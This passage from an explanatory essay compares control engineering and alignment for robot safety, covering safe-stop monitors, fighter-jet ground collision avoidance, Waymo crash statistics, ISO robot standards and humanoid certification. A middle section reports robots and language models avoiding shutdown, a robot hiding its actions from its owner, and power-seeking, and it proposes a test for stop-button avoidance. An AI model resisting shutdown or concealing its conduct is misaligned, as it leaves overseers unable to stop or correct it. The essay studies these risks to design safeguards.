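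A humanoid therefore needs a controller that brings it to a safe position, and the controller must be able to do so from wherever the robot happens to be. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the chance of success from a state x as

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr\big(\text{the robot reaches a safe pose within } T_{\max} \text{ without failing on the way} \mid x\big)$$

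A stop fails if the robot falls or hits something. The researchers tested the idea on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. They recorded real runs, replayed moments from them in simulation, and triggered the stop at each one. Then they trained a network to predict whether the stop would work. Most of the failures happened when the robot was standing still and its upper body hit something as it moved into the safe pose, because the stopping controller had no information about the robot's surroundings.

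On five new runs by the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, but it also raised a false alarm in 30% of the states from which a stop would work. In simulation, its recognition of dangerous states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when the floor had more grip than in its training. This accuracy is useful for finding weak points in a task, but too low to rely on for a stop button, which could fail without warning in one dangerous state out of 17. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a fallback in which the robot damps its joints if a proper stop looks unlikely to succeed.

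This work weakens the engineers' simplest argument, because a humanoid's stop depends on software that can balance 29 joints. That software is much larger and harder to verify than Carey's module. Engineers can still keep it separate from the task policy, as in the Simplex architecture, so that a wrong goal cannot interfere with it. But they then have to keep the robot out of states where the stop would fail, so the stop button depends on a safety filter.

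### A safe end for each task

The right way to stop also depends on what the robot is doing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that companies should approve an exit for each action, because stopping halfway can create risks of its own. The robot that froze beside a child with a hot pan is one example. In a home, other exits might look like this:

| When someone presses stop | Result of freezing or cutting power | Safer end |
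|---|---|---|
| The robot is helping a man out of a chair | He loses his support halfway up | Lower him back into the chair |
| The robot's gripper has closed on a finger | It may keep squeezing | Open the gripper |
| A humanoid is in mid-stride | It falls | Put both feet down and stand still |

Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawing permission from reporting a hazard. If the woman has changed her mind about the cooking, the robot can take ten seconds to put a hot pan down, but it has to stop at once if its arm is about to hit her. The robot cannot tell these situations apart from a single button, so a home robot may need a "finish safely" command as well as an emergency stop. Having both would also reduce the harm from false alarms. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments during tests, comparing what the robot does with the approved exit, and recording how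 long the signal takes to reach the motors.

But a slower exit gives some control back to the software. A robot allowed to finish safely before it stops could keep finding reasons why it has not finished. Engineers can prevent this with a time limit, after which the trusted controller takes over.

### How far the worry applies today

Most robots today cannot resist being stopped in the way alignment researchers describe. A factory arm that repeats a program has no representation of its stop button and no way to plan around it. A robot trained only to imitate people receives no reward for finishing a task, so the argument about coffee applies to it weakly at best.

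Robots that learn by trial and error are more of a concern. If somebody often stops a robot during training and it loses reward each time, it may learn to avoid that person even if it has no concept of being off, just as robots trained behind a safety filter learn to avoid interventions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a partial remedy by Orseau and Armstrong, who showed that some learning methods can find the best policy as if the interruptions had never happened, as long as they are not too frequent.

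Robots that plan with language models could in principle reason about the stop button. In tests that Thorstad reviews, most leading language models let a script shut them down partway through a set of maths problems, while a few often avoided being shut down until researchers made the instructions clearer.

Sinha and colleagues list power-seeking among the long-term risks of general-purpose robots. A robot given hard tasks might try to obtain more computing power, and even a robot with a harmless goal would have an incentive to stay switched on. Unlike a chatbot, a robot could gather physical resources or rearrange a room so that people saw less of what it did.

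Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind leave out too much. A robot may have goals besides its task, including respect for what people ask. Thorstad compares such a robot to a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A robot could likewise prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. This is a good objection to the claim that nearly any goal leads a robot to resist being stopped. But part of Thorstad's case concerns catastrophes that would ruin most of a machine's own goals, and that part applies less to smaller harms, such as a tea robot scalding someone's hand, which would ruin few of the robot's goals.

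### What each approach adds to the button

Control makes the robot stop when somebody presses the stop button, even if the robot has the wrong goal. The signal has to reach the motors or a protected stopping controller without passing through the policy, and the robot has to stay in states from which that controller can stop it.

Alignment matters more before anyone presses the stop button. A person can use the button only if she can reach it and knows that something is wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites Carey and Everitt's later requirement that a robot keep people informed enough to ask for a shutdown when it would help. A power switch cannot provide that information. One of Sinha and colleagues' examples of deception is a robot that sweeps rubbish under the rug whenever its owner is out of the room. The owner has no reason to press the button because she doesn't know what the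 robot is doing.

To test whether a robot avoids being stopped, builders could run it many times in two simulated homes that differ only in whether the stop button works. If the robot spends less time near the button in the home where the button works, training has taught it to avoid being stopped. Pressing the button at random moments would not reveal this, because the robot would stop correctly every time.

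## What can be shown before a robot is deployed?

The seller of a home robot has to convince a regulator, an insurer or a parent that it is safe before it has spent years in people's homes. Control engineers consider this the strongest part of their case, because they can prove that a filter keeps a robot out of the states defined as failures under stated assumptions, and an inspector can check both the proof and the assumptions. Nobody can prove in the same way that a trained model has the right goal, so its builders mostly test it in many situations and report how often it behaved well.

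Experience with aircraft, cars and factory robots suggests that the difference is real but smaller than it sounds. Certifiers rarely see a complete proof, and enough tests can be very convincing.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability p each time it does a task, and its builders watch it do the task n times without a failure. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to one in 20:

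$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trips without a spill, the tea robot might still spill on one trip in 100. To show that it scalds someone on fewer than one trip in a million, the builders need 3 million trips without a scald. One robot making ten trips a day would take about 820 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would take a month. If a robot scalds someone once along the way, the builders need about 4.7 million trips in total.

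The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and resemble the robot's later trips, and that the robot doesn't change. Strictly speaking, builders who retrain the policy should start counting trips again from zero.

To rule out rare harms, builders therefore need either a very large fleet, which exposes people to the robot while the evidence accumulates, or an argument that doesn't depend on counting failures. A proof is such an argument, but its assumptions need evidence too. Whether the tea robot can always brake at 1 metre per second squared, for example, depends on the floor, and 100 successful tests on randomly chosen floors cannot rule out that 3% of floors are too slippery. But engineers can deliberately test the worst floors, and the results stay valid when somebody retrains the policy.

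Testing the policy and the filter separately reduces the number of tests needed only if the filter does as well on the policy's own mistakes as it did on the test cases. Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure show that the policy proposes a dangerous action on at most one trip in 1,000, and another 3,000 show that the filter misses at most one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If the condition holds, multiplying the two rates gives at most one harmful trip in a million. Checking the condition would take a great many trips, because the policy makes so few mistakes.

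### A jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters is a case of runtime assurance in which the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. A warning can't help a pilot who has passed out, so the system has to fly the aircraft itself.

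FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains the design, which the project is adapting for smaller aircraft:

1. A monitor predicts where the aircraft is going.
2. It looks up the height of the ground along that path in a database on board.
3. If a collision is imminent, an autopilot takes over, rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, and pulls up.

Fighters climb so well that they need only this one manoeuvre. Slower aircraft climb less steeply but can turn tightly, so their version adds climbing turns to the left and right, and the monitor must choose among the three.

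The system waits as long as it safely can. If an aircraft flies at speed v, dives at an angle γ below the horizontal, takes t seconds to roll level, and then curves upwards with acceleration a, it loses a height of about

$$h = v\,t\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{a}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 234 metres of height if it takes one second to roll and then pulls up with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. The system could therefore leave the pilot in charge until about 2.3 seconds before impact, or somewhat earlier to allow a margin for error. In a 60-degree dive, it would have to act at 673 metres above the ground.

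The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and avoiding the ground last. If the system cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a pull-up in the wrong direction could cause a crash. Avoiding interference ranks above protection because pilots turn off a system that keeps taking the controls. Defence Blog notes that pilots can also override the system.

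A textbook safety filter intervenes whenever it cannot confirm that an action is safe, which is the opposite of what the fighter's system does. The fighter's order of priorities works because a competent pilot is usually flying, so doing nothing is usually harmless. It would also have suited MCAS on the 737 MAX, which acted on one false reading. But it would suit a home robot badly. If the filter switched itself off whenever the camera became unreliable, it would leave a policy that relied on the same camera in charge, even though a robot on wheels can usually just stop.

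*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force laboratory (AFRL) that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One of them was the pilot described in Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016). AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, which would prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The F-35 began to receive it in 2019.

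Aircraft are an unusually easy case for a limit, however. The ground does not move, surveyors have mapped it, and everyone agrees that hitting it is a failure. Even so, the Air Force bases its confidence on flight tests and saved pilots as well as on analysis of the design.

### Following distances and robotaxis

A car's failure set moves, and other drivers control much of it. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published a set of rules for this situation called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. The rules turn ideas such as "keep a safe distance" and "don't cut in recklessly" into formulas that software can check. The minimum distance behind another car is

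$$d_{\min} = \max\Big\{0,\;\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big\}$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case for both cars. The rear one accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes only at b_r, while the front one brakes as hard as it can, at b_f. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), ρ is half a second, a is 2, b_r is 4 and b_f is 8 metres per second squared. The rear car must stay 40 metres back. If its makers can promise that b_r is 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. The proof is exact, but the distance depends heavily on values that people have to choose and test.

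Mobileye's guarantee also concerns blame. A car that follows the rules can still be hit by one that doesn't, for instance from behind, but it will not have caused the crash. If every car followed the rules, none would collide.

Regulators like rules like this because a car either passes or fails. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) cites the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which sets specific following distances. The regulation also contains general requirements that no single test can settle, so a manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that its car meets them.

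Mobileye intended its rules as a check on a driving system that might be learned. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, also keeps a separate check but builds it differently. In an engineering post, Waymo (2026) rejects a pure "end-to-end" design, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because people cannot easily tell how such a network reaches its decisions. An independent onboard layer monitors every path the driving system proposes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says this layer is there because even the best models still hallucinate.

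The arrangement resembles Simplex, but Waymo describes the checking layer as AI-based too, so it lacks the small, verifiable monitor that Sha's design calls for. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the company's driver, the simulator that tests it and the critic that grades it are all built on one foundation model. Sharing a model saves work, but simulated tests would not reveal a blind spot shared by the driver and the simulator.

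The case for these cars therefore has to come largely from the road, and by now there is a lot of it. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
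| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row works out at about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The comparison group is everyone driving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The smallest drop in injury crashes, 48%, was in front-to-rear collisions. These include crashes where another car hits a Waymo from behind, which rules about the Waymo's own following distance can't prevent.

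The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Insurance claims partly address this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study covering 25.3 million miles found 90% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against drivers of the newest cars. The results also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo drives. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

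By the 3/n bound, Waymo's record in Los Angeles is enough on its own to suggest that it has a lower serious crash rate than human drivers, but its record in Atlanta is not. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles, so its true rate there is probably below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it also had none, but in only 8.6 million miles, so its true rate could be as high as 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. An average human driver would have about a one in seven chance of driving that distance in Atlanta without a serious crash.

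Deaths on American roads are rarer still, at roughly one per 80 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it had a lower death rate, and nearly 400 million if there were one death. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes.

Its totals also combine many versions of the software, because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. The totals therefore don't measure the safety of any single version. The results have been steady, though. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, made when Waymo had driven 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes. If updates often made the cars more dangerous, that figure would probably have got worse since then.

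Waymo judges whether a new version is safe enough to release using a safety case rather than this record. The safety case sets out the possible hazards, the acceptance criteria and the test results. Other companies also rely on judgement at this stage. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no universal threshold for how much testing is enough, and one participant stressed how hard it was to say how much road data would show that a system was mature. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends setting criteria for both the fleet's overall statistics and particular scenarios, and checking both sets after the cars are in service. The scenario criteria matter because good overall statistics don't rule out a rare and terrible mistake, such as the Cruise car pulling over with a woman underneath it.

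Robotaxis are strong evidence that trust in a learned machine can be justified without proofs. But Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles to get this far, and the figures cannot show how much the learned driver and the checking layer each contribute.

### Speed, distance and force around robot arms

Factory robots come closest to the control engineer's ideal. The main international standard, ISO 10218, has one part for companies that make robot arms and another for those that install them. It requires a risk assessment, safety functions with a stated reliability, and ways to stop the robot. The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements and includes guidance on robots working close to people, which ISO had published separately in 2016. That guidance gives two main methods for running an arm without a fence.

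*Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the arm far enough away to stop before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z$$

where v_h is the person's speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the robot's. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the arm then takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand can get past the sensor before the sensor registers it, and Z for errors in measuring both positions.

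Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then stops in 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres. A person is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. With 10 centimetres allowed for how far the person can reach before the sensors detect them, and another 10 for errors in measured position, the person must be at least 1.09 metres away. If the arm slows to a quarter of that speed, and its stopping time falls in proportion, about 51 centimetres is enough. The arm can therefore slow down as someone approaches instead of stopping as soon as they enter the room.

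*Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it below the level that causes pain. The 2016 guidance sets a limit for each part of the body. An arm that traps someone may press on a hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, but on the face with only 65. A brief bump on the hand or chest may reach twice the limit for trapping. Engineers can convert the force into a speed by treating the body as a spring:

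$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_h}+\frac{1}{m_r}\right)^{-1}$$

Here k is the stiffness of that part of the body, and m_h and m_r are the moving masses of the person and the robot. For the chest, the guidance uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a mass of 40 kilograms and a limit of 280 newtons for a bump. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms may then travel at up to 0.63 metres per second, and one with a moving mass of 2.5 kilograms at up to 1.15.

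An inspector can measure all of this with a stopwatch, a tape measure and a force gauge, whatever program the arm is running. The electronics that trigger the stop also have to be reliable. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a safety controller on a humanoid robot that meets "performance level d", which means the chance of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. Showing this by testing one such controller would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years, so engineers instead calculate the figure from the known failure rates of the parts, the use of duplicate circuits, and how often the controller checks itself. The calculation doesn't prove that the robot is safe or test the whole machine, and it works only because manufacturers have long records of how their components fail.

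### A humanoid without a cage

These rules suit balancing robots poorly, because a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots that move around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover factories. ISO's new standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, has reached the committee-draft stage, in which national bodies comment on the text. It will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it will not cover humanoids in homes.

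Agility Robotics, an American company that makes a humanoid called Digit, is helping to write it. Its *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit's protections changed. At first the robot had only a remote stop button. The company then added an external safety controller, but this created a new danger because the robot fell over if the connection dropped. Engineers next put a controller on board that could override the main computer and bring the robot to a controlled stop, but Digit still had to work behind barriers.

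In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without them. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses trained models and new sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the company will ship it in 2027 with a stop system from FORT Robotics. The system includes a pendant that a supervisor can use to halt a robot, and ways to give the robot information about its surroundings that its own sensors don't provide.

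Digit 5 shows how the two kinds of evidence get mixed. Keeping a distance from people is a classic limit, and engineers can measure how fast the robot sits down. But according to McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview with the robot's maker, the robot must first recognise that it is facing a human and "not a stone pillar". A trained model does this, and nobody has a table of failure rates for its parts. The company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even with no dangerous failures, that record would support a bound of only one in about 22,000 hours, far from one in a million. The hours also came from earlier models working behind barriers, so they are not evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people.

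Agility Robotics accepts that safety functions that use trained models need a different kind of safety case. It wants developers to measure how often and why their models fail, and to keep monitoring the models after the robots start work. It is also contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions. The company says robots in shops and homes will need much stronger evidence than robots in factories, and it plans to enter those markets later.

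### What the standards leave out

ISO 10218 takes the robot's task as given. This is reasonable for an arm that sprays car doors, since the people who installed it have already decided that the task is worth doing. But a home robot chooses among thousands of possible actions, and the tea robot could hand a toddler a hot mug while passing every test of speed, distance and force.

ISO 13482 lists wrong decisions by the robot among the hazards that a maker has to assess. But it sets no limit on how often a robot may misjudge what is dangerous, comparable to the 65-newton limit for contact with a face. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) also concentrated on physical safety, and the review found that standards were lagging behind the technology.

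China is moving fastest to fill the gaps. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write these standards by 2028, including ones for testing, safety and ethics. On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, one of them on ethical design. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), the ethical design standard would require humanoids to keep reminding people that they are robots, to get a user's active consent before intimate physical contact, and to have a single control that turns off their emotional mode. It would also ban designs that encourage emotional dependence. These rules go beyond preventing collisions and address what a robot should be for. An inspector could easily check several of them, but they don't address whether a robot would notice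 that the person reaching for the mug is two years old.

### Evidence that would change certifiers' practice

Certifiers could treat a trained person-detector more like a relay if they had a failure rate for it. An independent laboratory would have to count misses per encounter, because 1,000 video frames of the same man in the same light are not 1,000 independent trials. It would also have to test hard cases, such as crawling children, people half hidden by furniture, and glare. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000 encounters, the laboratory would need 30,000 encounters without a miss.

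By the same arithmetic, testing semantic safety requires tens of thousands of varied dangerous situations that developers have never seen. The best constitution on the ASIMOV benchmark averaged 84.3% agreement with people's labels. A certifier could use a result like that to reject a robot but not to approve one.

Simulation could provide the numbers, if certifiers had reason to trust it. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Robot makers could use simulation to publish predictions before a launch, including how many people their robots will bump, burn or trip per million hours, and then compare them with what happens. If the predictions were right for several products in a row,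 certifiers could accept simulated hours in place of some real ones.

That comparison requires accurate counts. American regulators require every operator of driverless cars to report its crashes, so outsiders can recalculate Waymo's figures. A similar rule for home robots would have to cover injuries and other harm, near misses, and hours of use. The reports should also include whether any limit on the robot was meant to prevent the harm, so that certifiers know whether to demand better engineering or evidence about the robot's goals.
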